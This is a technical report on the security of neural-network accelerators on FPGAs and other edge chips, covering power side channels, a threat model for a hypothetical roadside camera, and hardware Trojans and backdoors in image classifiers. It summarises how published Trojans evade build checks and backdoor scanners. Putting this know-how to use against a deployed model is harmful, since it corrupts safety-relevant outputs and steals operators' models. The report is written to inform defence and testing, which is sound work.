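# Security risks of running neural-network inference on FPGAs and other low-power edge hardware

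## How neural networks run on FPGAs and other small chips

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, a large set of numbers fixed during training. Inference means running the trained network on new data, such as a camera frame. Much inference happens in data centres, but cameras, sensors, vehicles and factory machines increasingly do their own on a small chip that draws a few watts. One common choice is the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic circuits the owner sets after manufacture by loading a configuration. *hls4ml* (Schulte, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that turns trained networks into FPGA circuits, and lists uses including particle-physics experiments at CERN, network firewalls, heart-signal monitoring, self-driving cars and spacecraft.

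A device in the field is easier to attack than a server in a locked room. An attacker can take down a roadside camera, read its memory, measure its power use as it runs, or disturb it until it makes mistakes. A supplier can also tamper with part of the design before the camera is built. The model may be worth stealing, the pictures may be private, and a wrong output may be dangerous, but the device has little power, time or chip area to spare for protection. A device's exposure depends heavily on where it keeps the weights, intermediate values and outputs, and on what physically changes in the chip as it computes.

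### One neuron by hand

A network consists of layers, and a layer consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a stored weight, adds the products together, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple activation function *f*:

output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

For example, a neuron with inputs 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, weights 0.62, −0.34 and 0.11, and a bias of 0.05 multiplies each input by its weight to get 0.496, −0.068 and 0.055. Adding these products and the bias gives 0.533. A common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the neuron outputs 0.533. The next layer takes this output, called an activation, as one of its inputs.

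Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which slide a small window of weights across the picture and repeat the same sum at every position. One example is the clean baseline network in *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026), a study of malicious logic in accelerators (circuits built to run neural-network arithmetic). The network sorts CIFAR-10 pictures, which are 32 by 32 pixels in colour, into ten classes, using six convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. The layer sizes imply about 1.5 million weights and a little under 60 million multiply-and-add steps per picture. The sequence of steps is the same for every picture, and only the values change.

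### The FPGA and the chip around it

The programmable part of an FPGA, its fabric, is a grid of small components. The most numerous are lookup tables (LUTs), tiny memories that each implement one logic function. A LUT with six inputs stores 64 bits, one output for each combination of inputs, so it can implement any logic function of six signals. Flip-flops hold single bits from one clock tick to the next. Block RAMs (BRAMs) hold larger amounts of data, dedicated multiplier blocks do arithmetic, and programmable wiring connects these components.

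The bitstream is the file that fills in an FPGA's lookup tables and sets its wiring. It can also set the initial contents of the memories, including the network's weights. Most FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off, so the device must reload the bitstream from flash or other storage at every start.

Many edge devices use an FPGA system-on-chip, which puts ordinary processor cores beside the fabric. *Architectural Design and Performance Analysis of FPGA based AI Accelerators* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour. The cores handle sequential work and control the accelerator, while the fabric does the heavy arithmetic. An on-chip bus called AXI connects the two to each other and to external memory (DRAM). Ahmed and colleagues used a PYNQ-Z1, a small development board whose chip has two Arm cores. Their utilisation figures imply a fabric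 of about 53,200 LUTs and 140 BRAMs, which is small by FPGA standards.

### Quantisation

Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, and circuits for those take up a lot of fabric. Quantisation replaces each number with a small integer multiplied by a fixed step. With 4-bit numbers and a step of 1/8, the weights of the neuron above become 5, −3 and 1, and its inputs become 6, 2 and 4. The circuit computes 30 − 6 + 4 = 28 and adds a bias of 3, for a total of 31. Each unit of that total represents 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64, so the answer is about 0.484, compared with the exact answer of 0.533. With 8 bits and a step of 1/128, the same procedure gives 0.527.

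Designers can round a network's numbers after training, or they can train it with low-precision numbers. Schulte and colleagues point out that the second method keeps accuracy at lower bit widths.

Umuroglu, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *FINN*, used binarised networks, in which every weight and nearly every activation is +1 or −1, stored as a single bit, 1 or 0. The hardware multiplies by checking whether two bits match and adds by counting the matches. With activations 1001 and weights 1101, three bits match and one does not, so the sum is 3 − 1 = 2. Adding up 128 bits took 376 LUTs by counting and 759 with ordinary signed arithmetic. Binarisation reduced accuracy, but less so in larger networks. On handwritten digits, a network with 256 neurons per layer had an error rate of 4.17% in binary form and 1.78% in floating point. With 4,096 neurons per layer, the rates were 1.17% and 0.91%.

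Memory is the other reason to use few bits. The CIFAR-10 network's 1.5 million weights take about 1.5 million bits in binary form and more than 12 million at 8 bits per weight. The 140 BRAMs on the PYNQ-Z1 hold roughly 5 million bits in total, which is enough for the binary weights but not the 8-bit ones. Whether the model has to be stored in external memory therefore depends partly on quantisation.

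### Dataflow accelerators

FINN is now a compiler as well as a paper. The compiler and hls4ml both produce dataflow accelerators, in which every layer has its own circuit and data streams from one layer to the next. In the CIFAR-10 design, software on the processor cores places the image in DRAM. A direct memory access (DMA) engine, a circuit that moves data without occupying the processor, then feeds the pixels into the first layer. That layer's sliding-window unit stores a few rows at a time and passes 3×3-pixel patches to a matrix-vector unit, which holds the layer's weights, computes weighted sums and compares each one with a threshold. The resulting bits pass through a small buffer into the second layer, which starts work before the first has finished. The last layer produces ten scores, a block named Label Select picks the highest, and a DMA engine writes the answer to DRAM.

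External memory holds only the input image and the network's output. Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, built a similar FINN design on a related board, the PYNQ-Z2, and kept all its parameters in LUT-based memory and BRAM. Such designs store activations in shift registers or small BRAM buffers between the layers.

hls4ml offers a more extreme option. Its "Latency" strategy builds each weight into the multiplier circuit that uses it, so the compiler can delete multiplications by zero and replace others with a shift and an addition. The weights then exist as the shape of the logic, and no memory holds them at all. The alternative "Resource" strategy, meant for larger models, stores them in BRAM. With the weights fixed at build time, a copy of the bitstream is also a copy of the model under either strategy, if an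 awkward one to read.

Ahmed and colleagues ran their design at 100 MHz and classified 1,995 pictures per second with 84.19% accuracy. The design used 48% of the chip's LUTs and 71% of its BRAM. Their post-implementation power figure for the chip is 2.085 W, which works out to about a thousandth of a joule per picture.

### Folding

Giving every weight its own multiplier would make a dataflow design extremely fast and, for most networks, far too big. Folding shares a smaller number of multipliers over several clock ticks. In FINN's scheme, a layer with an *X* by *Y* table of weights gets *P* processing elements, each of which handles *S* inputs at once, and finishes in

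(*X*/*P*) × (*Y*/*S*) clock ticks.

Folding a layer means reusing its multipliers over several clock cycles, which saves hardware but takes longer. A layer with a 6 by 4 weight matrix needs 24 multipliers when unfolded. Folded onto three processing elements that each handle two inputs at a time, it needs 6 multipliers and takes (6/3) × (4/2) = 4 clock cycles. In hls4ml, a single number called the reuse factor controls this trade-off. The slowest layer limits the speed of the whole pipeline, so designers fold each layer by an amount that makes all of them take about equally long.

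Umuroglu and colleagues measured the effect of folding by building two versions of a small digit-recognition network on a larger board, one for speed and one to keep up with a video stream. They then ran the fast version again on a very slow clock.

| Version | Clock | Images per second | LUTs | BRAMs | Chip power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly folded | 200 MHz | 12.4 million | 91,131 | 4.5 | 7.3 W |
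| Heavily folded | 200 MHz | 12,200 | 5,155 | 16 | 0.4 W |
| Lightly folded, slow clock | 250 kHz | 15,731 | 91,131 | 4.5 | 0.2 W |

The heavily folded version needs 16,384 clock cycles for its slowest layer, so at 200 million cycles per second it processes about 12,200 images per second. It uses about an eighteenth of the LUTs. This matters for security as well as cost, because any protective circuit has to fit within the area and power that remain after folding.

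### Engines that process one layer at a time

The second main design uses one general engine for every layer. The best-known example is the deep-learning processing unit (DPU) from AMD, which bought the FPGA maker Xilinx in 2022. According to AMD's *DPU IP Details and System Integration*, the DPU is a processor with its own instruction set, and a compiler translates each network into a file of instructions and weights. Changing the network requires loading a different file but not a new bitstream, which a FINN design needs whenever the network layout changes.

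AMD's *Architecture of the DPUCZDX8G* (2023), the guide to the version of the engine for Zynq UltraScale+ chips, lists eight sizes. The smallest performs 256 multiplications and 256 additions per clock cycle, and the largest performs 2,048 of each.

Xilinx's *DPU IP Product Guide* (2019) includes an example system with a camera. The image arrives over a standard camera link, dedicated blocks convert the raw sensor values into ordinary colours, and a DMA engine moves the frame into DRAM. The DPU also fetches its instructions from DRAM. It processes the network layer by layer, reading in weights and activations and keeping what it can in on-chip buffers to reduce memory traffic. Whatever does not fit goes back to DRAM until a later layer needs it. The final scores also go to DRAM, where software on the processor cores reads them.

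AMD lists the size of every item that its DPU keeps in DRAM for one sample network. Weights and biases take 5.3 million bytes, intermediate results 2.2 million, instructions 45,600 and the output 1,024. The input takes 150,528 bytes, the size of a 224 by 224 colour picture at one byte per colour channel. So nearly everything an attacker might want from a DPU system, including the model and the pictures, passes through DRAM, which is usually a separate chip that the processor cores can also reach. A dataflow design exposes much less in DRAM, so its security depends mainly on protecting the bitstream.

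### Other small chips

Most other edge devices work more like the DPU than like FINN. A fixed engine steps through the layers, and the model is a file in memory. Chatterjee and colleagues write that purpose-built silicon offers the best performance and energy efficiency, but that its circuit can't be changed after manufacture. Google's Edge TPU is one such chip, which Google rates at 4 trillion operations per second for about 2 W. Phones and many cameras contain a neural processing unit (NPU), a block of similar circuitry inside the main chip. Manufacturers seldom publish the NPU's power separately, but a phone can shed only a few watts of heat in total, which roughly limits how much power the NPU can sustain.

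Nvidia's Jetson modules combine processor cores with a graphics processor. Nvidia rates their power draw from about 7 W for an Orin Nano on its lowest setting to 130 W for a Thor. Microcontrollers are single chips with a simple processor and often less than a megabyte of working memory. They run very small networks, usually as plain software, and draw much less power, from milliwatts to a few hundred milliwatts.

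### Why power use depends on the data

All these chips obey the same physics. When a wire inside the chip changes between 0 and 1, the circuit charges or discharges a small capacitance, and that costs energy. The power that goes into this switching is called dynamic power, and it follows the formula

*P* = *α* × *C* × *V*² × *f*

Here *C* is the total capacitance of the wires and gates, *V* the supply voltage, *f* the clock frequency and *α* the switching activity, the average share of that capacitance that switches per clock cycle. (Textbook versions of the formula differ by a factor of two because textbooks count switches differently.) Dynamic power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so cutting the voltage by 10% reduces dynamic power by 19%.

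In the slow-clock experiment in the table, Umuroglu and colleagues cut the frequency *f* by a factor of 800, but the power fell only from 7.3 W to 0.2 W. The formula predicts that dynamic power also fell 800-fold, to about 0.01 W. If so, nearly all of the remaining 0.2 W was static power, which a chip draws whether or not anything switches.

In a running device, *C* is fixed and *V* and *f* are usually close to constant, but *α* depends on the values that pass through the circuit. Changing an 8-bit register from 00000000 to 11111111 switches eight bits, while changing it to 00000001 switches one, so the first change uses about eight times as much dynamic energy. In a neural network, those values come from the weights and the input, so power use faintly reflects both, and attackers can exploit this. Power use also reflects the circuit's layout. When Lomet and colleagues averaged 800 recordings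 of their FINN design's power use, they saw a repeating pattern whose frequency rose in proportion to the number of processing elements working in parallel.

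## Deciding who could attack the device and what they would gain

A chip's power use depends on the data it handles, but this is a security risk only if somebody can measure the power and wants the data. A threat model is a document that assesses such risks for one device. It lists what the owner could lose, who could cause the loss, and which attacks the design has to withstand. Engineers should write it before they choose any defences, because a small device can't support all of them.

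1. List the assets, meaning the things whose loss would hurt someone. Write down where each one sits when the device is off and where it travels when the device runs.
2. Estimate the damage from losing each asset, and note whether it stops at one unit or extends to every unit in service.
3. List the positions an attacker could work from, with the access, equipment, skill and time that each demands.
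4. Match positions to assets. Where two routes lead to the same asset, assume the attacker takes the cheaper one.
5. Rank what remains. Record every attack that the design will not resist, with the reason, and go back to the list when a supplier, a software feature or a newly published attack changes the answers.

### An example camera

For example, a roadside camera could use a Zynq-7020, the FPGA system-on-chip on the PYNQ-Z1 board, to run the binarised CIFAR-10 network that Ahmed and colleagues tested on that board. Nine of the network's 12 layers hold weights. At baseline, the network is 84.19% accurate and classifies 1,995 pictures per second, while the chip draws about 2.1 W. The image sensor, external memory and network link would draw additional power. If the camera classified one picture from each frame at 30 frames per second, the accelerator would be busy about 1.5% of the time.

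The camera is hypothetical. A real one would need larger images and more suitable classes, since only two of CIFAR-10's ten classes (cars and trucks) are road vehicles. The example is useful because its speed, accuracy and power figures all come from one published design that fits the chip.

Suppose the operator owns several hundred identical cameras and trained the weights on its own pictures. Each camera runs Linux on the chip's two processor cores, loads its bitstream from a flash chip, and uses a mobile link to report results and receive updates. The bitstream contains the weights, and nobody has added any protection yet.

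### What an attacker might want

*Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues, 2019) sorts attackers by whether they want to steal the model, invade users' privacy, corrupt the output or stop the device from working. Each goal targets one asset, but it helps to count the model's weights and structure separately, for a total of five, because they leak in different ways and differ in value.

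A thief who copied the **weights** could sell the model or use it without paying to train it. Isakov and colleagues add that a copy makes it much easier to find inputs that make the network produce wrong outputs, and may reveal something about the training data. The camera's weights take up about 190 kilobytes, so anyone who gains access to them can send them elsewhere in seconds.

The network's **structure** is the number, type and size of its layers and, on an FPGA, how the designer folded them. Lomet and colleagues treat the hardware layout as something an attacker must learn before targeting the weights or inputs. The camera's network follows a published FINN example, so its structure is largely public.

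**Input data.** The camera sees people, vehicles and perhaps number plates.

**Correct outputs.** The operator relies on the camera to report what actually passed.

**Availability.** Isakov and colleagues give the example of an attacker who stops a smart camera from classifying recordings so that it raises no alarm. They limit such attacks to networks whose running time varies with the data, because an ordinary feed-forward network takes the same time on every input. That limit is too narrow for a camera on a pole, because an attacker can also disable the camera by cutting its cable.

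### Four positions to attack from

The times below are rough planning estimates.

| Position | Access | Equipment | Skill | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of tools or circuits | The compiler, a purchased circuit or the build computer | A computer | FPGA design | Weeks of preparation, then nothing per unit |
| Software on the device | A running process | None beyond the device | Programming, plus statistics for side channels | Seconds to hours once inside |
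| Another circuit in the same fabric | Space in the fabric and a way to send readings out | A sensor circuit | FPGA design and signal analysis | Days or weeks of preparation, then many recordings |
| Person holding the device | A stolen, borrowed or purchased unit | Anything from a flash reader to a chip laboratory | Hobbyist to specialist | Minutes to months |

A supplier attacks before the camera is built. Ahmed and colleagues assume the attacker is a rogue employee, or someone who controls part of the FINN build environment, and has no access to the trained network or its training data. Such an attacker can still corrupt the outputs. A supplier who also wants weights or pictures needs some way to get them off the device.

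An attacker's software can arrive as ordinary malware or inside a malicious update. *AmpereBleed*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, showed that a process with no special privileges can identify the architecture of a neural network running on a ZCU102, a development board that costs $3,234. Linux on that board lets any process read the electrical current sensors, which refresh every 35 milliseconds by default. The attackers trained a classifier on sensor recordings of known networks running on AMD's DPU. Given three seconds of readings, the classifier then picked the correct architecture out of 39 with 99.7% accuracy, compared with 2.6% for guessing.

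That attack reveals the network's structure, but little of the camera's network structure is still secret. Recovering pictures would also be difficult, because the camera's accelerator could process about 70 of them between two sensor readings. Production boards often leave out such sensors.

*SideLine* (Gravellier, Dutertre and colleagues, 2020) showed another way for software to measure power on the camera's chip family. The circuit that keeps signals from external memory correctly timed adjusts a delay as the chip's voltage drifts, so software can roughly estimate the voltage by reading the delay setting. On a Zynq-7000, a program on one processor core used this to recover the full encryption key that the other core was using. The program needed permission to read the memory controller's registers, and the Zynq test ran without an operating system, although a similar attack worked under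 Linux on another chip. The attacks targeted encryption software, not a neural network. Malware with that much privilege on the camera could more easily read pictures from DRAM and probably copy the bitstream from flash.

An attacker who has the device can measure its power or emissions from close by, probe the wires on the circuit board, or open the chip. Isakov and colleagues, who distinguish these three approaches, assume that board probing leaves no evidence, while opening a chip needs a specialist laboratory, often destroys the chip and may take several units. On a device that keeps its model in DRAM, a probe on the memory wires can record the weights as they load. The camera keeps its weights on the chip, so the same probe would capture only pictures and results, and someone trying to steal the model would target the flash chip instead.

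Anyone who can put an object in front of the lens can try to mislead the network, even if they hold none of these positions. The threat model should list this attacker separately.

### What changes outside the data centre

A thief with a ladder can reach a camera mounted on a pole, and it may be days before anyone notices. The camera may stay in place for ten years while attackers keep publishing better methods. Operators are often slow to update such devices because a failed update can mean sending out a crew. Attackers can also get into the device through the update channel, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

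Identical units make an attack easier because an attacker can buy one, practise on it in private and record its behaviour before going near the real target. Isakov and colleagues describe a timing attack that begins this way, and the classifier in *AmpereBleed* also needed recordings made in advance. The supply of units can be large. Zhang and colleagues report that Subaru has sold more than a million vehicles whose driver-assistance systems use chips of this general type.

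If every camera in a fleet holds the same weights, an attacker who extracts them from one unit has the whole fleet's model, which can justify an expensive attack that destroys the chip. An attacker who wants the pictures gets only those from the camera they probe, and has to repeat the attack on each additional camera.

Small devices also have fewer resources for protection. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on attacks and defences and summarises a 2024 survey of microcontrollers by Huckelberry and colleagues. That survey found masking (splitting secret values into random shares) and standard encrypted connections too demanding for those chips, but secure boot practical. The camera has more spare resources than a microcontroller, including about half of its LUTs.

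The amount of research on a threat is a poor guide to how well engineers can defend against it. In a review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, about a quarter of the attack papers and half of the defence papers concerned theft of intellectual property. Roughly a third of the attack papers covered attacks that use misleading inputs, but none of the defence papers addressed these attacks.

Moving inference to the device removes some risks, because the pictures do not have to cross a network or sit on somebody else's server. Isakov and colleagues also expect software side channels to matter less at the edge, because fewer other people run programs on a device that serves one user.

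### The neighbour on the same FPGA

Much of the research on FPGA attacks assumes that the attacker and the victim rent parts of the same cloud FPGA. Their circuits are logically separate but share the wiring that supplies power. When the victim's circuit switches heavily, the voltage dips and nearby logic slows slightly. The attacker builds a time-to-digital converter (TDC), a circuit that measures how far a signal travels in a fixed time, and infers the victim's activity from changes in that distance.

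Power side-channel attacks between customers sharing an FPGA are physically feasible, but cloud providers do not yet rent out FPGAs that way. Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, acknowledge that their attack is not yet possible on Amazon's F1 service or its successor, F2, because both give each FPGA to one customer at a time. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also described F1's FPGAs as dedicated to the rented machine. On F2, AWS divides each FPGA into two partitions and keeps one for its own supporting circuit, so the customer shares the chip only with Amazon. Zhang and colleagues say that no commercial service has yet adopted sharing between customers. *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions* (2025) adds that a provider could physically isolate its users if the threat became real.

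Etim and colleagues also made the attacker's job easier. They amplified the victim circuit's signal and slowed the circuit to 25 MHz, whereas cloud accelerators typically run at 100 to 300 MHz. The victim was a single filter from a network's first layer, and only the sensor was active alongside it. The attacker knew the design and when each computation began. Etim and colleagues acknowledge these conditions and call the work a proof of concept. They argue that it is worth doing now because researchers have already built systems for sharing FPGAs and cloud providers are exploring the idea.

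That may happen, but a customer on F1 or F2 faces no threat from another customer's circuit today. The experiments are more useful as evidence of what a sensor in the FPGA fabric can detect, regardless of who put it there. On an edge device, a supplier could insert one.

Designers often buy ready-made circuit blocks (IP cores) for jobs such as communication or signal processing. Knichel, Moos and Moradi (2020) note in *The Risk of Outsourcing* that vendors often deliver these without readable source code, which leaves room to hide a sensor. They put a TDC on a custom chip, some distance from a small encryption circuit, and recovered the secret key from the sensor's readings alone. Each part of the key took between 40,000 and 250,000 recordings. The experiment shows that a hidden sensor can work, but because it targeted a cipher on fixed silicon, it doesn't show how well one would work against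 the camera's network.

A bought-in block recreates the shared-FPGA situation when all of these hold:

- It draws power from the same supply network as the accelerator.
- It runs while the accelerator does, and can tell roughly when each inference starts.
- It has a way to send readings out, such as a network port or memory that other software can read.
- The buyer can't inspect it well enough to rule out a sensor.

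Lack of space would not prevent the attack. The sensor in the Etim experiment used less than 7% of the logic on a PYNQ-Z2, which has as many LUTs as the camera's FPGA. The sensor's designers caution that fitting a sensor in doesn't guarantee a useful signal, because the signal also depends on how both circuits are placed and wired.

An attack may be easier from a supplier's block than from a cloud tenant's circuit, because the block is part of the system and may have access to the signals that start each inference. If the block already processes the pictures, the attacker doesn't need a sensor to steal them. A hidden sensor matters most in a block that should have no access to either the pictures or the model.

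If the operator builds the whole fabric from source code it has checked, an attacker has few ways to place a hostile circuit beside the accelerator. The attacker could compromise a build tool or use malware with permission to reload the fabric, although that malware could replace the accelerator instead.

### Filling in the camera's table

| Asset | Supplier | Software on the cores | Circuit in the fabric | Person with the camera |
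|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hidden circuit with a way out | Copy of the bitstream | Voltage readings; difficult | Copy of the flash chip, or power measurements |
| Structure | Already largely public | Already largely public | Already largely public | Already largely public |
| Pictures | Hidden circuit with a way out | Direct read from DRAM | Voltage readings; difficult | Probe on the memory wires |
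| Correct outputs | Altered logic | Altered results in DRAM | Disturbed supply voltage | Replaced bitstream or disturbed chip |
| Availability | Hidden off-switch | Stopped accelerator | Disturbed supply voltage | Cut cable |

Copying the flash chip ranks first because it needs cheap equipment and one stolen camera, and it yields the weights for the whole fleet. Malicious software ranks next because it can reach almost everything, and an attacker who controls the update channel can reach every camera at once. A corrupt supplier is probably rarer, but encrypting or signing the bitstream won't help if the operator unknowingly signs a tampered one.

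An attacker who can read the camera's flash chip has little reason to steal the weights by measuring power. Power measurement becomes a higher-priority threat once the flash contents are encrypted. A hostile circuit in the FPGA fabric remains a low priority unless the design includes a block that nobody can inspect. The operator can't prevent someone from cutting the cable, so the threat model should accept that risk and require the traffic centre to detect when a camera stops transmitting.

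## Checking design tools and bought-in circuits for hidden logic

A signed bitstream can still contain a hardware Trojan, which is malicious logic that somebody hid in the design before it was signed. A Trojan has a harmful effect, such as a wrong output, and a trigger that sets it off, such as a set number of processed images, a pattern in an image or a particular memory address. Until the trigger occurs, the circuit works normally and passes ordinary tests.

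A Trojan can enter a design like the camera's at several points:

- FINN and hls4ml write the accelerator's source code, so anyone who alters the compiler can alter every design it produces.
- The vendor of a licensed circuit block can hide logic in it before delivery.
- Someone who can rewrite the stored bitstream can change the finished circuit, unless the chip authenticates the file at start-up.
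- A chip factory can add logic to a fixed chip. Factories make FPGAs blank, before the customer's design exists, so it is much harder for them to build in a Trojan aimed at one particular network.

### A counter in the compiler's output

FINN describes each layer in C++ code, and a second tool turns that code into a circuit, a step called high-level synthesis. Ahmed and colleagues altered FINN so that it added malicious code to the last layer. The attack doesn't change the model file, so checking that file won't reveal it.

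The added code collects the layer's ten class scores in a small buffer, counts the pictures, and changes the scores when the count reaches a number *N*, which the researchers set to 5. In the periodic version the count then restarts, so the attack hits every fifth picture. In the persistent version it hits the fifth picture and every one after it. The researchers tried three changes: adding 255 to the score for class 3, swapping the scores of two classes, and subtracting a large amount from the score for class 3. They measured these accuracies on a PYNQ-Z1 board:

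| Change to the scores | MNIST, periodic | MNIST, persistent | CIFAR-10, periodic | CIFAR-10, persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.96% | 92.96% | 84.19% | 84.19% |
| Add to class 3 | 76.20% | 10.12% | 69.80% | 10.00% |
| Swap two classes | 89.67% | 74.74% | 81.38% | 68.97% |
| Subtract from class 3 | 91.43% | 84.33% | 83.29% | 78.84% |

MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits. The worst setting labels nearly every digit a 3, which is correct only for the roughly one-tenth that are 3s.

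Simple arithmetic predicts the periodic result. Four pictures in five go through untouched, with 92.96% accuracy. The fifth always comes out as a 3, which is right 10.12% of the time. The expected accuracy is

4/5 × 92.96% + 1/5 × 10.12% = 74.37% + 2.02% = 76.39%

The measured value was 76.20%. The 0.19-point gap is small enough to depend on which digits happened to fall in every fifth place. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives 69.35%, compared with a measured 69.80%.

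Forcing one class on every *N*th picture lowers accuracy by (*A* − *p*)/*N* points, where *A* is the normal accuracy and *p* is the forced class's share of the pictures. With *N* at 1,000, the MNIST network would lose about 0.08 points, too little to notice in an accuracy test.

The Trojan is also hard to spot from its effect on logic use, power or throughput. On the CIFAR-10 design, it added between 211 and 635 LUTs, at most 2.5%. Estimated power changed by no more than 11 milliwatts out of about 2.1 watts, and usually fell. Throughput fell by at most 1.5%.

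### Why short tests miss a counter

FINN includes a check that compares the design's output with a known correct answer at several stages of the build. Ahmed and colleagues found that this check accepts one input at a time and resets the design before each one.

Each test picture raises the Trojan's count from 0 to 1, and the reset then puts it back to 0. An engineer could test ten thousand pictures this way without the count ever reaching 5.

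Leaving out the reset helps, but a run of *k* pictures brings the count only to *k*, so it misses the Trojan if *N* is larger than *k*. An attacker who can guess the length of the test can set *N* above it.

With *N* at 5, an ordinary accuracy test on the real board would quickly expose the versions that add to the score for class 3, because MNIST accuracy would drop to about 76% or lower. Subtracting from that score on every fifth picture lowers accuracy by only about 1.5 points, which a tester might overlook. The strongest settings therefore show the gap in FINN's check but aren't especially stealthy. Ahmed and colleagues note that an attacker could choose a larger *N*. A counter with 32 flip-flops can count to about 4.3 billion, which would take the roadside camera four and a half years at 30 pictures per second.

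### Thirty weights swapped inside a licensed block

An older attack needs no access to the compiler. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, hid a Trojan in the DPU, a general-purpose engine that Xilinx sold as a licensed block. The vendor of a block like this doesn't know which networks its customers will run, so the attack has two stages. Someone first hides a programmable circuit in the block. Later, an attacker extracts the model from a device in service, works out which weights to change, and loads the replacements into the hidden circuit. Warnecke and colleagues consider this attack realistic for nation-states and multinational corporations.

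The circuit sits where weights arrive from DRAM and compares the address of each incoming load with a short stored list. When an address matches, it replaces the 16-byte lines that contain the target weights with its own lines. The model in DRAM never changes, so a cryptographic check of the stored file still passes.

The researchers tested the attack on a network that recognises German traffic signs. The altered weights made it classify a stop sign as a right-of-way sign whenever a patch covering 6.25% of the picture was present. The researchers calculated the changes using 30 photographs of stop signs from their own city and none of the original training data. Before quantisation, changing seven weights was enough for a 90% success rate. On the DPU, which uses 8-bit weights, 30 changes gave 78.15%, and the rate levelled off at about 83% with 40 or more. Accuracy on ordinary signs stayed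 at about 94%, the same as for the unaltered quantised network.

With 30 changes, the Trojan made the DPU's circuit 0.24% larger and added no delay. As a shortcut, the researchers loaded the replacement weights by updating the bitstream instead of building the hidden loading channel that the attack would need on a fixed chip. An attacker who can already update an FPGA's bitstream has simpler options, so the experiment is more worrying for fixed chips, which the researchers used the FPGA to represent.

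### A backdoor split between model and chip

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern. Software tools can often find one in a model because the whole path from the pattern to the wrong answer is in the weights. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that splits this path in two. The attacker is a hardware manufacturer who receives the customer's model and deploys it on a custom chip.

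The manufacturer adjusts the weights of one to three neurons so that these neurons output unusually high values when a 3×3-pixel square appears in the picture. They have little effect on the rest of the network, so the model still classifies the picture correctly. On the chip, one small circuit reads a few bits of the neurons' outputs. When the values are high enough, a second circuit raises the score of the attacker's chosen class.

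The one-neuron attack lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a common image network, on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures from 92.9% to 92.6%. The tampered design assigned 100% of pictures with the square to the attacker's class, compared with 0.6% on untampered hardware. The three-neuron version succeeded on 93% to 100% of such pictures, depending on the network and dataset. Neural Cleanse and MNTD, two tools that scan models for backdoors, flagged none of the altered models.

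The added circuits took up at most 0.1% of the chip's area. They increased the power use of the smallest design by up to 3.4% and barely changed that of the larger ones. These are estimates from design software for an old 45-nanometre process, and nobody manufactured the chip. Amgain and colleagues call the Trojan undetectable, but they ran no hardware detection tests because they judged them impractical. All their models used 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the three-neuron circuit reads a number's exponent. The camera's binarised activations have no exponent, so it is unclear whether the attack would work there.

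Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has observed widespread hardware Trojan attacks on deployed accelerators. For now, Trojans in neural-network chips are a laboratory result, and buyers should take that into account when deciding how much to spend looking for them.

### What a buyer can check

No single check covers all three attacks. The entries below are inferences from how each attack works, not test results.

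| Check | Counter in FINN's code | Swapped weights in the DPU | Split backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long run, scored for accuracy | Found if the run outlasts the counter and the loss is large | Missed | Missed |
| Picture-by-picture comparison with software | Found if the run outlasts the counter | Can be found, but only after the attacker loads the weights | Found if the owner has a clean copy of the model |
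| Reproducible build | Found if only one build machine is compromised | Missed | Missed if the vendor does the building |
| Reading the generated code | Found by comparison with a clean version | Missed, because the source is encrypted | Visible if the vendor supplies the source |
| Netlist analysis | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Formal equivalence checking | Missed if the counter outlasts the proof | Missed without a trusted design to compare with | Possible in principle, but the network is too large |

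### Long runs on the real board

The camera's accelerator can process 1,995 pictures per second on a test bench, about 66 times its rate in service. Ten years at 30 pictures per second is roughly 9.5 billion pictures, so a bench run covering the camera's whole life would take 55 days. Using more boards doesn't shorten this, because each board's counter starts from zero.

Restarting the camera every night makes hidden counters much easier to test for. A counter in the fabric loses its value whenever the device reloads its bitstream, so with nightly restarts it cannot get past 2.6 million pictures, which a bench run can cover in 22 minutes. Testing for a trigger that measures time instead of counting pictures would take a full day's run. This method fails if the Trojan can save its count in flash or other permanent storage, which might be possible for a block with its own memory access.

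For long runs, the engineer can loop through the same few thousand pictures and look for any answer that changes. A feed-forward network has no memory, so it should give the same answer each time it sees the same picture.

This approach does little against a trigger in the picture itself, because test pictures will almost never contain the attacker's patch, however long the test runs.

### Comparison with a software reference

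An accuracy test can miss a Trojan that rarely acts. A Trojan that forces one class on every thousandth picture would lower the camera's accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, well within the normal variation between test sets. Comparing the board's answer for each picture with the answer from a software copy of the network would reveal about nine in ten of the forced answers. The rest would match because the network already puts about a tenth of the pictures in that class.

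The software has to copy the accelerator's arithmetic exactly, including the rounding, or harmless differences will hide malicious ones. Exact agreement is achievable. *BitLogic* (2026), which describes a way to train networks built directly from LUTs, reports that when the generated hardware code for every reported network was simulated on the full test set, each predicted class matched the software's. *Spiking Neural Network inference on FPGAs with hls4ml* (2026) reports agreement of about 98% or more at bit widths above 10. A buyer who accepts 98% could miss a Trojan that changes the classification of one picture in fifty. It's safer to demand an exact match and an explanation for each exception.

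Comparison can sometimes expose the other two attacks too. Once an attacker has loaded replacement weights into the DPU, those weights can also shift the scores of ordinary pictures, even when the winning class stays the same. Warnecke and colleagues agree that comparing many outputs with those of the software version can reveal discrepancies, though it doesn't identify the trigger. A new device would pass because its Trojan is still empty. The owner therefore has to repeat the test on devices in service.

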